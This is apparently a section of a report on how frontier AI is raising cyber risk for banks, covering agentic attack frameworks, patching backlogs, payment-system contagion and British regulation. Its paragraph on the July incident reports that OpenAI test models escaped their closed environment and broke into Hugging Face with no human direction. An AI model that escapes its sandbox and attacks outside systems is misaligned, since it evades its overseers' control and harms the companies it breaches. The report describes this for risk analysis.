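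The NCSC based this on incidents that organisations in several sectors had reported, but did not say how many there were. The agents tried one weakness after another in systems connected to the internet. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks took services offline, while others gave the attacker a foothold that an agent or a person could use later. Compared with people working without such tools, the agents searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

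The best-known victim is the European Commission, which was breached in October. Martin writes that Artex was "reportedly" behind the breach, which is weaker evidence than a published investigation. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, so finding it on a network would not identify the attacker.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any person directing the attack. The FSB's August letter to the G20 cited the incident, according to The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*. The incident is good evidence that a model can attack a real company, but it didn't involve a criminal or a bank.

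The biggest financial thefts of the autumn are much weaker evidence about AI. In early November, the French banking group Crédit Mutuel Arkéa confirmed that attackers had stolen about €100 million from an account belonging to the bank itself. They got in through a supplier, according to *Cyberattackerna mot banker rusar* (Colliander, 2026). At the end of October, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance by emptying its "hot wallets", the accounts it keeps connected to the internet. It was the largest crypto theft ever reported, more than four times the previous record, the $1.5 billion stolen from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

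TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, blamed North Korea for the Binance theft. That attribution doesn't show how the theft was carried out, and neither Colliander nor Claims Journal reports that AI played a part. Claims Journal mentions Binance straight after "a series of high-profile breaches attributed to AI tools", so a reader could easily mistake the theft for one of them.

### The case for scepticism

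Most successful attacks still begin in familiar ways. In the NCSC's latest annual review, 88% of incidents at large organisations started with an attack on a public-facing application, an attack on a remote-access service, a deceptive message to staff, or the misuse of a valid account. Even attackers linked to hostile states often used flaws that already had a patch.

The AI-assisted attacks fit the same pattern. The NCSC said in its November post that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability". Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, described the flaws that agents were finding as "low sophistication and well understood" in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026). So far, criminals are not known to be using AI for the advanced exploit writing that made the laboratory results worrying. This offers some reassurance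 to banks that have done the basic security work well.

Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. He told Reuters that minor intrusions were spiking but that the number of severe incidents his company handled had stayed level.

All this is good evidence that attackers have not needed new methods, but weaker evidence that AI makes little difference, because the statistics record how attackers got in, not how much effort it took. If an AI agent finds a forgotten password in minutes, the incident is recorded as misuse of a valid account, just as it would be if a person had spent a week finding it. AI could therefore greatly increase the number of attacks without changing the share that use each method. The sceptics' argument about severity is stronger, because if attacks took much less effort, serious harm should eventually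 increase.

One possible reason it has not done so yet is that criminals who break into a company still have to negotiate and collect the money. Guy Segal, Sygnia's chief executive, described a case in which an American firm had agreed to pay a ransom, but the gang told it to wait because they were too busy. One anecdote proves little, but it suggests that break-ins can increase faster than losses while people still do the negotiating and collecting.

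### Why the authorities want to act before the data

British officials accept much of the sceptics' description. Launching the annual review on 3 November, Horne said that the danger was growing because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". He warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

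Horne's evidence was the number of flaws being discovered. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, and Linux kernel developers had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC published its warning about agentic frameworks. This makes Horne's forecast seem more plausible, although "marked" could describe a rise from a very small base.

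Officials have good reason not to wait for better figures. When the NCSC published its annual count in November, the oldest incidents in it were 14 months old and the newest more than two months old. A bank that waited for a clear upward trend in these figures before preparing could be a year or more behind the attackers. The FPC member who cited the NCSC's earlier figures argued that Mythos and GPT-5.5 were only the first visible examples of what was coming, so firms could not stand still.

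On its own, this argument would justify preparing for almost any danger that has not yet arrived. It is stronger here because laboratory tests show that the models have the necessary skills, and because most of the recommended defences also work against ordinary criminals. Expensive measures that help only against very capable AI attackers are harder for officials to justify, because nobody can yet tell from the incident figures how large or how near that danger is.

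### What would settle the disagreement

Severe incidents are the first thing to watch. If AI mainly produces more low-effort attacks on careless targets, minor intrusions will keep rising while severe ones stay level, as they have in Rapid7's data. If officials' forecasts are right, severe incidents should start rising too, probably some months after the minor ones.

The NCSC says good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. A run of breaches at banks that had installed their patches and protected their logins properly would therefore be strong evidence that attackers had become more capable. So would ordinary criminals regularly using flaws unknown to the software's makers. Agents that were harder to detect would also be a bad sign, because banks currently benefit from how easy the frameworks are to spot.

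The FCA's monthly figures will help if it publishes more about them. The surge of June 2023 passed, and October's may pass too if a few suppliers were behind it. If the total stayed near 38 for several months and the affected firms had no supplier in common, that would be much harder to explain without a lasting change in how attackers work. To link that change to AI, the regulator would also have to ask firms what their investigators found, such as traces of a known framework or commands that arrived faster than anyone could type.

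## Why patching falls behind

Attackers often use flaws that already have a patch. Some victims are careless, but well-run banks also leave known flaws open for days or weeks because they have to test each change before applying it to systems that handle customers' money. AI models are now adding to the queue of fixes much faster than before, while people still do most of the work of clearing it.

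### How a fix gets through a bank

Suppose a security researcher finds the missing check in the statement app. She tells the supplier privately and, as is common, gives it about 90 days before publishing her findings. The supplier reproduces the fault, writes a fix, makes sure the new version still works for its hundred banks and releases it with a notice describing the flaw. Until then the banks can do very little, because they cannot change the supplier's code and may not know that anything is wrong.

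Once the notice appears, each bank has to work out which of its machines, if any, run the affected version. This can take longer than the repair. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free software component used in thousands of products. Many companies spent weeks finding out which of their systems contained Log4j.

The bank's security team then ranks the fix against all the others. Most teams start from a standard severity score between 0 and 10, which doesn't account for where a particular bank uses the software. A flaw scored 9 that affects only an isolated test machine may matter less than one scored 6 that affects the customer login page.

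Engineers install the fix on a copy of the system and check that balances, payments and reports are still correct. A manager or committee approves the change after reviewing the test results and the plan for undoing it. Installation often waits for a maintenance window, a few quiet hours at night or on a weekend, and many banks freeze changes around busy dates. Finally, someone has to confirm that every affected machine is running the new version.

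In 2017, the security team at the American credit bureau Equifax told staff to patch a web component within 48 hours, but a vulnerable system went unpatched. The US Government Accountability Office found that the notice had gone to an out-of-date list of recipients and that a scan a week later had missed the system. Attackers used the flaw to copy data on about 147 million people.

### Where the days go

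In the FCA's *Frontier AI cyber resilience*, a review published on 2 September 2026, British firms gave fairly consistent accounts of delays in patching, according to GRIP's *UK regulator's multi-firm review*. Firms that used frontier models were finding flaws faster than they could deal with them. Experts discarded many of the models' findings, but the genuine ones still put considerable pressure on the people who write, test and install fixes. The FCA told firms to look for bottlenecks in checking findings, engineering staff, patch testing, emergency approvals and proof that a repair had worked. A month later, *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with* (Hodge, 2026) reported the regulator's warning that firms' existing controls could not keep up.

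The FCA published no figures for how long British banks take to fix flaws. The consultancy Projective Group, in *Why vulnerability management is now a board level operational resilience issue*, puts most financial firms' deadlines at weeks to months. Projective sells advice on the problem, but Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, has no such interest. Its *Evolving opportunities and risks in artificial intelligence and its adoption* (2026) also found that fixes often came too late. At a European forum on cyber risk, participants complained that firms had to "solve a 20-year problem in 6 months", according to ORX, an association for managers of operational risk.

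Much of that 20-year problem is in banks' core systems, which keep the master record of every account. Some are decades old, and many other programs depend on them in ways that nobody has fully documented, so a small change can require a lot of testing. The accounting and consulting firm Crowe, in *How frontier AI models redefine vulnerability management*, also points to small technology teams and short maintenance windows. The oldest products may have no patch because their makers have stopped supporting them. According to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*, the NCSC advises replacing such products or bringing them back into support, starting with anything attackers can reach from outside. Replacing a core banking system can take years.

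Suppliers' software causes a different delay, because even a bank with excellent engineers has to wait for the supplier's patch. Some firms told the FCA that they were asking suppliers whether they used AI to search for flaws, how they would tell customers about the results and how quickly they could fix the flaws. Cloud software partly solves this problem because the supplier installs the patch for all its customers, but the bank then cannot test the change first.

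### The race that starts with a patch

Attackers can work back from a patch to the flaw it fixes, more easily for some software than for others. Anyone can read the changed lines in open-source software, sometimes before the finished update reaches users. If the supplier keeps its code private, attackers can still use a tool to find the differences between the patched and unpatched programs.

Working out how to attack a flaw from its patch used to take rare skill and patience. A large update can mix one security fix with dozens of harmless changes, and suppliers ship programs in machine code, which is slow for people to read. After finding the flaw, the attacker still had to write an exploit. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos wrote exploits for recently patched flaws in hours, so a bank that takes three weeks to install a patch can no longer count on attackers taking longer.

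Suppliers could describe their fixes more vaguely, but anyone could still compare the old and new code, and banks would find it harder to rank the fixes. Holding back the patch would be worse, because another researcher or a criminal might find the same flaw. The remaining option is for customers to install patches sooner. In June the Bank's industry group, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, told firms that they might have to cut installation time from weeks to days, and sometimes hours, while considering the effect on services, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026).

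### An illustrative backlog

Suppose a bank receives 400 fixes each week and can safely install 300 (both figures are invented). The backlog grows by 100 a week, so after 12 weeks it contains 1,200 fixes, which would take four weeks to install. In general, if *a* fixes arrive each week and the bank installs *c*, the backlog after *t* weeks is (*a* − *c*) × *t*. If the bank installs fixes in the order they arrive, a new one waits (*a* − *c*) × *t* ÷ *c* weeks.

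The danger to a bank depends on how soon attackers have an exploit. The table compares the danger when they have one 30 days after a patch comes out with the danger when they have one after five.

| Fix arrives at the end of week | Backlog | Wait for installation | Days exposed if the exploit takes 30 days | Days exposed if the exploit takes 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 7 days | 0 | 2 |
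| 6 | 600 | 14 days | 0 | 9 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 28 days | 0 | 23 |
| 24 | 2,400 | 56 days | 26 | 51 |

The bank stays ahead of slow attackers until about week 13, and its managers could easily believe that the process works. It falls behind fast attackers in the third week. By the end of week 12, the bank's queue holds the last three weeks' arrivals, and roughly 900 of the 1,200 fixes are more than five days old.

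Attackers have historically exploited only a small share of published flaws, so most of those 900 would probably never cause harm. But the share was small partly because exploits were hard to write, and AI is making that easier.

If the bank hires enough engineers to install 400 fixes a week after week 12, the backlog stops growing, but every new fix still waits three weeks. To clear the backlog over the following 12 weeks, the bank would have to install 500 a week, two thirds more than its original rate.

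Ranking fixes by exposure helps much more. Suppose 60 of the 400 weekly fixes are for systems that an attacker can reach from the internet or could use to get to payments. If the bank always installs these first, they wait only for their own testing. That leaves room for 240 of the other 340 each week. The backlog still reaches 1,200, but it contains only fixes for less exposed systems, and a new fix added to it then waits five weeks instead of four.

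All of this depends on the bank ranking flaws correctly. If it wrongly puts six of the 60 exposed flaws in the ordinary queue each week, about 21 misranked flaws will be waiting there by week 12. AI makes such mistakes more likely because, as firms told the FCA, frontier models can combine several low-rated flaws into one serious attack. A team that sorts only by severity score would leave those flaws until last. Several firms have therefore started to rank flaws by the disruption the whole attack could cause. The NCSC recommends Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorisation, which replaces the single score with questions such as whether attackers already use the flaw and how exposed the system is.

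A bank can also reduce the number of flaws it has to patch urgently. In Risky Business' *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"* (2026), the NCSC's technology chief argued that patching faster would help organisations only to a point, and that they should connect fewer systems to the internet. If a bank cannot patch a flaw yet, it may be able to temporarily block the route attackers would use to reach it. For example, it could switch off statement downloads for a day, which would annoy customers but protect their data.

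### When the update itself stops the service

A bank could install more fixes if it skipped testing, but some of them would break its systems. Bailey (2026) warned of this in a letter of 9 July to Parliament's Treasury Committee. He wrote that even if nobody used AI maliciously, the extra flaws could become a source of systemic risk, because firms and suppliers would have to make changes much faster and more often. In *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, raised the same concern about outages.

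The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 is the best-known case of a faulty update. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows to look for signs of attack, and a serious error there can stop the whole computer. That morning the company sent out new instructions for recognising attacks. The instructions called for 21 pieces of data, but the software already on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it went outside its permitted memory and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's program for checking updates had approved the file because of a separate fault.

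CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and the London Stock Exchange's company news service temporarily stopped publishing. The update was dangerous for the same reasons that fast patching is, although it wasn't strictly a patch because it did not remove a vulnerability. CrowdStrike sent it automatically to a huge number of machines that all had the same weakness.

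CrowdStrike could have prevented most of the damage by sending the update to 1% of machines and waiting two hours before releasing it to the rest. About 1% of the crashes would then have occurred. The company has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive such updates. Banks can also stage their own patches by installing them on a few machines and watching those machines before continuing.

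This works well for faults that appear immediately, but some appear only when the bank runs its overnight or month-end processing. In June 2012 staff at the Royal Bank of Scotland upgraded the software that updated accounts overnight, noticed problems and removed the upgrade without first testing the removal. The two versions were incompatible, and the resulting failure disrupted banking for more than 6.5 million customers. Regulators later fined the group £56 million.

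Another example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off between leaving flaws unfixed and causing outages. If one installation in 1,000 causes an outage, a bank that installs 300 fixes a week has an outage about every three weeks. If it tests less so that it can install 500 a week, and the failure rate doubles, it has one every week. The extra outages might be worth accepting to fix flaws on the login page sooner, but not to fix flaws on an isolated machine that no attacker is likely to reach.

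### How defenders use the same models

While Anthropic and OpenAI kept Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 from the public, software makers used the models to find and fix flaws in their own products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. Starting with software makers was sensible, because one fix by a supplier can protect all its customers. This approach also meant many banks would first see the results as a large number of new patches. Whitehouse called this a "patch wave" and expected it to force organisations to deal with weaknesses they had tolerated for years.

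By July, Bailey wrote, many regulated firms were using the latest AI models available to them for defence, but only trusted partners could use the most powerful versions. The Bank of England was also working directly with leading AI companies on its own defences. Bailey did not say which British banks had Mythos or how they had obtained it, and he treated details of individual firms' AI tools as confidential. The FCA's review does not name firms or give totals for the flaws they found or the money they spent. The public therefore cannot judge whether British banks have used their head start well.

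Software makers are more open about their results. By 22 May Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software and had disclosed 1,596 of them, about 7%, to 281 projects, according to *Frontier AI implications financial stability*, an article by the banking trade body UK Finance. Someone has to check each finding before reporting it, so the other 93% were not necessarily false alarms. The gap shows roughly how much faster vulnerabilities were being found than checked and reported. Also in May, Palo Alto Networks, which usually reported fewer than five flaws in its products, published 26 entries covering 75 security issues.

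Firms told the FCA that the quality of the model mattered less than its "harness", meaning the tools, permissions, information and human checks around it. A model given information about which systems support payments can help rank its findings. Without that context, it may produce a long list of theoretical weaknesses that staff have no time to investigate. Some firms have started with small trials to find out where their repair process gets held up before searching more widely for weaknesses. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* includes advice on designing harnesses.

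Using an outside company's model also has risks. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports that the NCSC advised organisations to consider their legal and security duties before sending source code to an AI provider. A bank should be at least as careful with the model's findings, because a list of its unpatched flaws would be very useful to an attacker.

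### Whether finding flaws helps defenders more

The optimistic argument is that a program contains a limited number of flaws, so the easy ones should gradually run out if suppliers keep searching with strong models. Once a supplier removes a flaw and customers install the patch, no attacker can use it again. Suppliers can also search new code before they release it, which outside attackers cannot do, and they have the original source code and know what the program is supposed to do. In the AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the institute and the NCSC also see uses for AI beyond finding flaws, including strengthening system settings and improving threat detection.

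The pessimistic argument is about the time before that happens. An attacker needs only one useful flaw and one bank that has not fixed it, so defenders have to fix every such flaw at every bank. If each of the hundred banks that use the statement app has a 95% chance of installing the patch before an exploit appears, five will on average be too late, and better searching for flaws does not protect them.

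Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, doubts that the head start is long. It noted that cheap open-weight models can reproduce many of the discoveries made with Mythos, and said it was "no longer safe" to assume that hostile actors would lag by many months, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. Researchers who reproduce a discovery may already know where to look, so their success is weaker evidence that a cheap model would have found the flaw unaided. But the ability to reproduce discoveries is a serious problem once a patch has shown attackers where the flaw is.

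Bailey thought the balance would depend on how quickly firms improve their repairs, whether the next advances in AI are more useful for attack or defence, and how soon malicious actors get the strongest models. Banks control only the first of these. AI could help them by writing fixes and tests as well as finding faults, which would make the optimists' case much stronger. But banks would still have to find maintenance windows and persuade suppliers to support discontinued products. Defenders will probably gain in the long run for modern software that is updated often, but faster discovery is more likely to help attackers for the next few years for old core systems and any bank whose repair queue is growing.

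### The British regulators' practices of November 2026

On 19 November the PRA, the FCA and the Bank published *Effective practices: cyber risk and resilience management relating to artificial intelligence*. They wrote that AI was reducing the cost, skill and time an attack requires, and that advanced systems can let attackers exploit flaws within hours or days instead of weeks or months (Financial News, *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch*, 2026).

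Their main recommendation is to move from periodic patching to "exposure management", in which a bank monitors its systems continuously, starting with those that face the outside world and working inwards. The bank looks for wrong settings and gaps in security as well as faulty code. This is close to the ranking in the backlog example, and it would also catch weaknesses that no supplier will ever patch.

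The regulators encourage automatic patching where feasible, especially "hot patching", which updates a system without interrupting service. Hot patching removes the wait for a maintenance window, but a faulty update can still do damage, so a bank would be wise to install these updates in stages.

They are cautious about AI as a defence. The same model can give different results when it assesses the same system twice, so staff have to validate its output. They wrote that access to an advanced model "does not automatically create or enhance effective cyber defence", and that the people overseeing it must be able to change the outcome. They also want boards to seek assurance that controls will work during an incident, not just that they are well designed.

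The claim that attackers could act within hours is credible, and laboratory tests support it, at least for writing exploits. It is less clear how often criminals move that fast. A bank that treated every patch as an emergency would exhaust its staff and cause outages for little benefit. But banks do need to be able to fix an exposed system within hours when a dangerous flaw appears, and they should practise doing so.

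Firms seem to recognise the problem. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of respondents expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years, and 64% said awareness of frontier AI had most increased management's attention to vulnerability management and patching. The survey measured concern, though, and patching backlogs can grow even when management is concerned.

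The practices are neither binding nor part of the regulators' formal expectations. The three authorities published them alongside separate draft guidance on cyber risk, which is open for comment until 26 February 2027. According to Shepherd, that guidance explains how existing rules apply to cybersecurity and adds no new ones. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, defended the approach: "Our response shouldn't always be more rules."

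A fixed deadline for every serious flaw would push banks to install patches they had not tested properly, but a rule can be narrower. In 2021 the American cyber agency CISA ordered federal departments to fix flaws that attackers were already using, usually within two weeks for newly discovered ones. A similar British rule for banks' internet-facing systems would still let banks decide when to install most patches, and it would let supervisors see which banks were falling behind before an attacker did.

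## How one breach can spread through the financial system

Banks pay one another all day, so a bank that stops working soon causes problems for the rest. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (March 2024), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described three ways trouble can spread. The first two are operational contagion, where a stoppage at one firm stops work at others, and financial contagion, where it leaves them short of money. The third is loss of confidence, where customers and lenders pull back from firms they fear may be next, including healthy ones. Vermeulen, Sydow and colleagues (2025) use the same three categories in *Cyber resilience stress testing from a macroprudential perspective*, published in a European Central Bank bulletin.

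### Operational contagion

Operational contagion starts when a firm or supplier stops providing something that others need to operate. In January 2023 criminals attacked ION, whose software processes trades in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as oil), with ransomware. The brokers that used ION still had working computers, but they couldn't get at their trade data, so many went back to processing trades by hand.

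The disruption spreads through what firms share, such as a supplier, a data feed or a payment system, and it spreads further when they have few alternatives. ION had a large share of a small market, so its customers could not immediately switch to a rival. Disruption can also affect the public. When Visa's European network partly failed in June 2018, 5.2 million card transactions in the UK and elsewhere did not go through properly.

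Substitutes and manual work usually stop the disruption from spreading. Shoppers whose Visa cards failed, for example, could use cash or another card network. But staff who can enter a thousand payments by hand cannot enter a million. The Bank of England also warns that several firms may be counting on the same backup, which may not have enough capacity for all of them. Security firms were already turning victims away in October 2026, even though there had been no attack on the whole banking system.

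### Financial contagion

Financial contagion can begin when a payment does not arrive. Banks settle large payments using reserves, the money they hold in accounts at the central bank, and each relies on incoming payments to fund its outgoing ones.

Suppose a bank called Northbank normally sends £10 billion and receives £10 billion a day. An attack disables the system that creates its payment instructions. The other banks can still pay Northbank, because the central bank moves money between accounts on the sender's instruction alone. By the evening, Northbank holds £10 billion more than usual and four other banks together hold £10 billion less. The table shows the banks' reserves if they all carry on as normal (all figures are invented).

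| Bank | Reserves at the start | Missing payments from Northbank each day | Reserves after one day | Reserves after two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £5bn | £4bn | £1bn | −£3bn |
| B | £2bn | £3bn | −£1bn | −£4bn |
| C | £3bn | £2bn | £1bn | −£1bn |
| D | £2bn | £1bn | £1bn | £0 |
| Total | £12bn | £10bn | £2bn | −£8bn |

A negative figure is money the bank has to borrow. If payments are spread evenly over a ten-hour day, Bank B runs out after six hours and 40 minutes. It needs £1 billion by the evening, and the other three have £3 billion between them, so they could easily lend it. But if every bank wants to keep £1.5 billion in case things get worse, nobody will lend. The four banks together are then £4 billion short of what they want to hold, so caution alone has made the shortage four times as large.

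Northbank fails to send the same £10 billion each day, but the amount the banks need to borrow rises from £1 billion on the first day to £8 billion on the second because they have already used up their spare reserves.

A central bank can fix this part of the problem by lending reserves to Bank B. It creates reserves, so it cannot run out of them. Bank B would pledge assets as collateral in case it does not repay. A loan to Northbank would not help, because Northbank already has too much cash.

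However, lending does not deliver the missing payments. The £10 billion that Northbank failed to send includes wages, invoices and house purchases, and the details of who should get what are stuck in its systems. If a builder is waiting for £200,000 from a Northbank customer, a loan to Bank B helps the builder only if Bank B lends the money on. If the attacker has also altered Northbank's records, lending will not establish who owns what.

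The other banks could protect themselves by stopping payments to Northbank. If they did so after two hours, Northbank would have taken in £2 billion instead of £10 billion. But then Northbank's customers would not receive their wages either. The authorities would have to choose between a shortage of reserves and more people without money.

Missed payments can also cause losses. Traders have to pay clearing houses margin, a deposit against possible losses. A firm that has the money but cannot send it may still be in default, and the clearing house may then start to close out its trades.

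### The New York Fed's model of an attack

In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, carried out a similar exercise with real payments. They used 2018 data from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion on an average day, and the five most active banks sent close to half of that.

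For each day of the year, they deleted all the payments sent by one of those five banks, left every other payment as it was, and recalculated the reserves each other bank would have held that evening. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves fell far enough below their usual level.

On average, the attack impaired only 6% of the other institutions, but these held 38% of the assets because the biggest banks mostly pay one another. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), lowered the 38% estimate to 31% of the network.

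Both figures are easy to overinterpret. An impaired bank in this model has unusually low reserves but is far from bankrupt. The economists could not observe the reserve level at which each bank would consider itself in trouble, so they inferred it from the bank's past behaviour. The main scenario also excludes emergency lending by the Federal Reserve.

More worryingly, the average shortage in the study grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth. Some of that growth probably occurred because spare reserves hid most of the damage on the first day, as in the Northbank example. An attacker who knew the worst date to hit a particular bank could do considerably more harm than one who chose at random. On 9% of days, a group of American banks with less than $10 billion in assets each could have impaired at least one of the largest institutions, a risk that supervisors could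 miss if they watched only the largest banks.

The study also looked at what happens if banks hoard cash by holding back their own payments. This impaired few additional banks, but the payments held back could exceed 2.5 times the daily output of the US economy. That is only roughly 5–7% of the value Fedwire carries on an average day, depending on whether annual output is divided by calendar days or working days.

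Kotidis and Schreft (2022), whose work the Bank of England summarises, provide some evidence for this mechanism from a cyberattack on an American technology supplier. The attack made it harder for several banks to send payments over Fedwire, so other banks received less money than they expected. Those banks drew on their reserves or borrowed from the Federal Reserve and from each other, and the shortage spread no further. The model therefore seems right about how a shortage starts, but its main scenario leaves out the borrowing that stopped this one.

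### Loss of confidence

The FPC thought a loss of trust was the most likely route from a disruption to financial instability, because banks have workarounds for the other two but nobody can quickly restore it.

News of a breach at one bank can cause trouble at others because people don't know which other banks are affected. If one of the hundred banks using the statement app announces that criminals have copied its customers' statements, payments still work and no bank is short of money. But customers of the other 99 cannot tell whether their own bank had installed the patch. Large depositors may move their money to be safe, and banks may stop lending to one another until they know more.

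In an ordinary bank run, people hurry because the first to withdraw get paid in full. Eisenbach and colleagues point out that a cyberattack can weaken that motive at the bank under attack, since a bank that can't make payments can't pay even the first customers who ask. But customers of other banks can still withdraw, and a rumour may be enough to make them do it.

Deposit insurance, which in the UK covers up to £120,000 per person at each bank, normally calms savers. It works less well in a cyberattack because it protects them if a bank fails, while their immediate fear may be that they won't be able to buy food for a few days. Most large companies also have far more than £120,000 in the bank.

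Reliable information would help more. The New York Fed economists suggest that the authorities could name the affected banks or certify that key banks are unharmed, though they doubt that information alone would always prevent a panic. Certifying banks quickly would also be hard. Financial firms took more than half a year on average to discover a breach, according to 2020 figures the economists cite, so a bank that has found no intruder on the first morning cannot be sure that there is none. If a regulator certified a bank and had to withdraw the certificate two days later, few people would believe the next one.

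### The Bank of New York in 1985 and ICBC in 2023

A software fault, not an attack, caused the best-known payments failure at a single bank. In 1985 the Bank of New York handled a large share of trading in US government bonds, taking delivery from sellers and passing the bonds on to buyers. On 21 November the fault stopped it from sending bonds out, so it collected no money from buyers. Bonds kept coming in, and for each one the Federal Reserve's system automatically took the price from the bank's account and paid the seller.

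That evening the New York Fed lent the bank about $23 billion against collateral, then the largest loan the Federal Reserve had made to one bank. After engineers got the software working, the bank delivered the bonds and repaid the loan. The interest for the night was about $5 million.

Northbank ends up with too much cash, while the Bank of New York ended up with far too little, because the two systems have different rules. A central bank would therefore have to lend to Northbank's neighbours in the first case, but to the stricken bank itself in the second. The 1985 loan was also fairly safe because the bank had the bonds to pledge, its records were sound, and the New York Fed knew the cause was a fault. After an attack, a central bank might have to decide on a loan of that size within hours, without being sure the bank's records were accurate.

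In November 2023, ransomware forced ICBC Financial Services, the American brokerage of China's largest bank, to disconnect its systems. The brokerage cleared trades in US government bonds for other firms. Staff put the details of unsettled trades on a USB stick and sent it across Manhattan by messenger. For a time the brokerage owed $9 billion to BNY Mellon, which settled its trades, and the Chinese parent put in money to cover the debt.

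Some clients sent their trades through other brokers. The Bank of England credits these alternatives with limiting the damage to some disruption in the bond market. The rescue therefore depended on a rich parent company, spare capacity at rival brokers and a way to settle trades by hand. Sending a messenger with a USB stick works only if the receiving firm has a working computer. If the same ransomware had stopped BNY Mellon, which settles bond trades for most of the market, the brokerage could not have settled its trades this way.

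### Why shared software makes simultaneous failures likelier

Suppose each of ten banks has a 1% chance of suffering a crippling attack in any year. If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least three banks are hit in the same year is about 1 in 9,000. Now suppose all ten run the same product, and the only danger is a flaw in it that would bring them all down together. The chance of at least three failures is then 1 in 100. Each bank's own risk is still 1%, so a risk manager who looks only at her own bank would see no difference.

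When banks use the same product, their risks of a breach are linked but not identical, because they configure it differently and patch it at different speeds. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 was close to the extreme case, in which every customer fails at once. AI probably makes simultaneous failures more likely, since an attacker with an exploit for a common product can use agents to try it on every customer in the same week. Eisenbach and colleagues modelled the failure of a technology supplier to several large and medium-sized banks. Banks with 60% of the assets became impaired, compared with 38% after an attack on one large bank.

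Shared software can cause simultaneous outages without a successful attack. In *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat*, Morina (2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 central banks were monitoring a global cyber threat while security agencies told organisations to update immediately or take systems offline. Taking a system offline is sensible for one bank, but if many banks do it at once, their customers lose the service just as they would in an attack.

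Cloud computing concentrates the risk further. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud business in Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world, including those of Lloyds Bank and Halifax in the UK. A small bank's own computer room would probably fail more often than Amazon's, so moving to the cloud gives most banks fewer outages, but it also makes it more likely that many banks will have outages at the same time. This can harm the financial system even when it benefits each bank. A bank could pay for a second cloud supplier, but keeping its software and data ready to run on both is expensive.

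### The critical third parties regime

British regulators traditionally dealt with banks' suppliers indirectly, by telling banks to manage their outsourcing well. This gave regulators little influence over a company like Amazon, for which any one British bank is a minor client. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 therefore allowed the Treasury to designate a supplier as a critical third party if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA can recommend suppliers for designation.

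The regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025. A designated supplier must identify the people, systems and subcontractors its important services depend on, test how it would cope with severe disruption, and report serious incidents to the regulators and to the financial firms it serves. The regulators can demand information, order an outside review and direct the supplier to act. As a last resort, they can restrict its services to financial firms. This would be hard to do, because the banks that depend on the supplier would suffer first. Banks remain responsible for their own choice of suppliers.

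These rules don't apply until the Treasury designates a supplier. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had designated none in the year since the rules took effect. The committee wanted the most important cloud and AI companies designated by the end of 2026. Under a similar EU law, the EU's financial authorities had already named 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

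Even a long list of designations would not cover every shared weakness. Many websites run on PHP, a free programming language maintained by a community of developers. The NCSC's *Critical security issue affecting PHP* urged British organisations to prepare for immediate updates. The Treasury cannot sensibly designate a programming language, so regulators still depend on each bank to know what software of this kind it uses and to patch it.

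### What the IMF and the FSB warn of

The International Monetary Fund made the fullest version of the argument about shared software in June 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (IMF Note 2026/005), Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues worry that AI could help attackers find flaws in widely used software faster and exploit them at many firms at once, turning what used to be separate incidents into a single large one. They do not expect AI to invent new kinds of attack.

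Banks may not solve the problem themselves, because a breached bank bears its own losses but not those of the banks waiting for its payments. It therefore has too little reason to spend on security. This is a good argument for regulation, and it would hold without AI.

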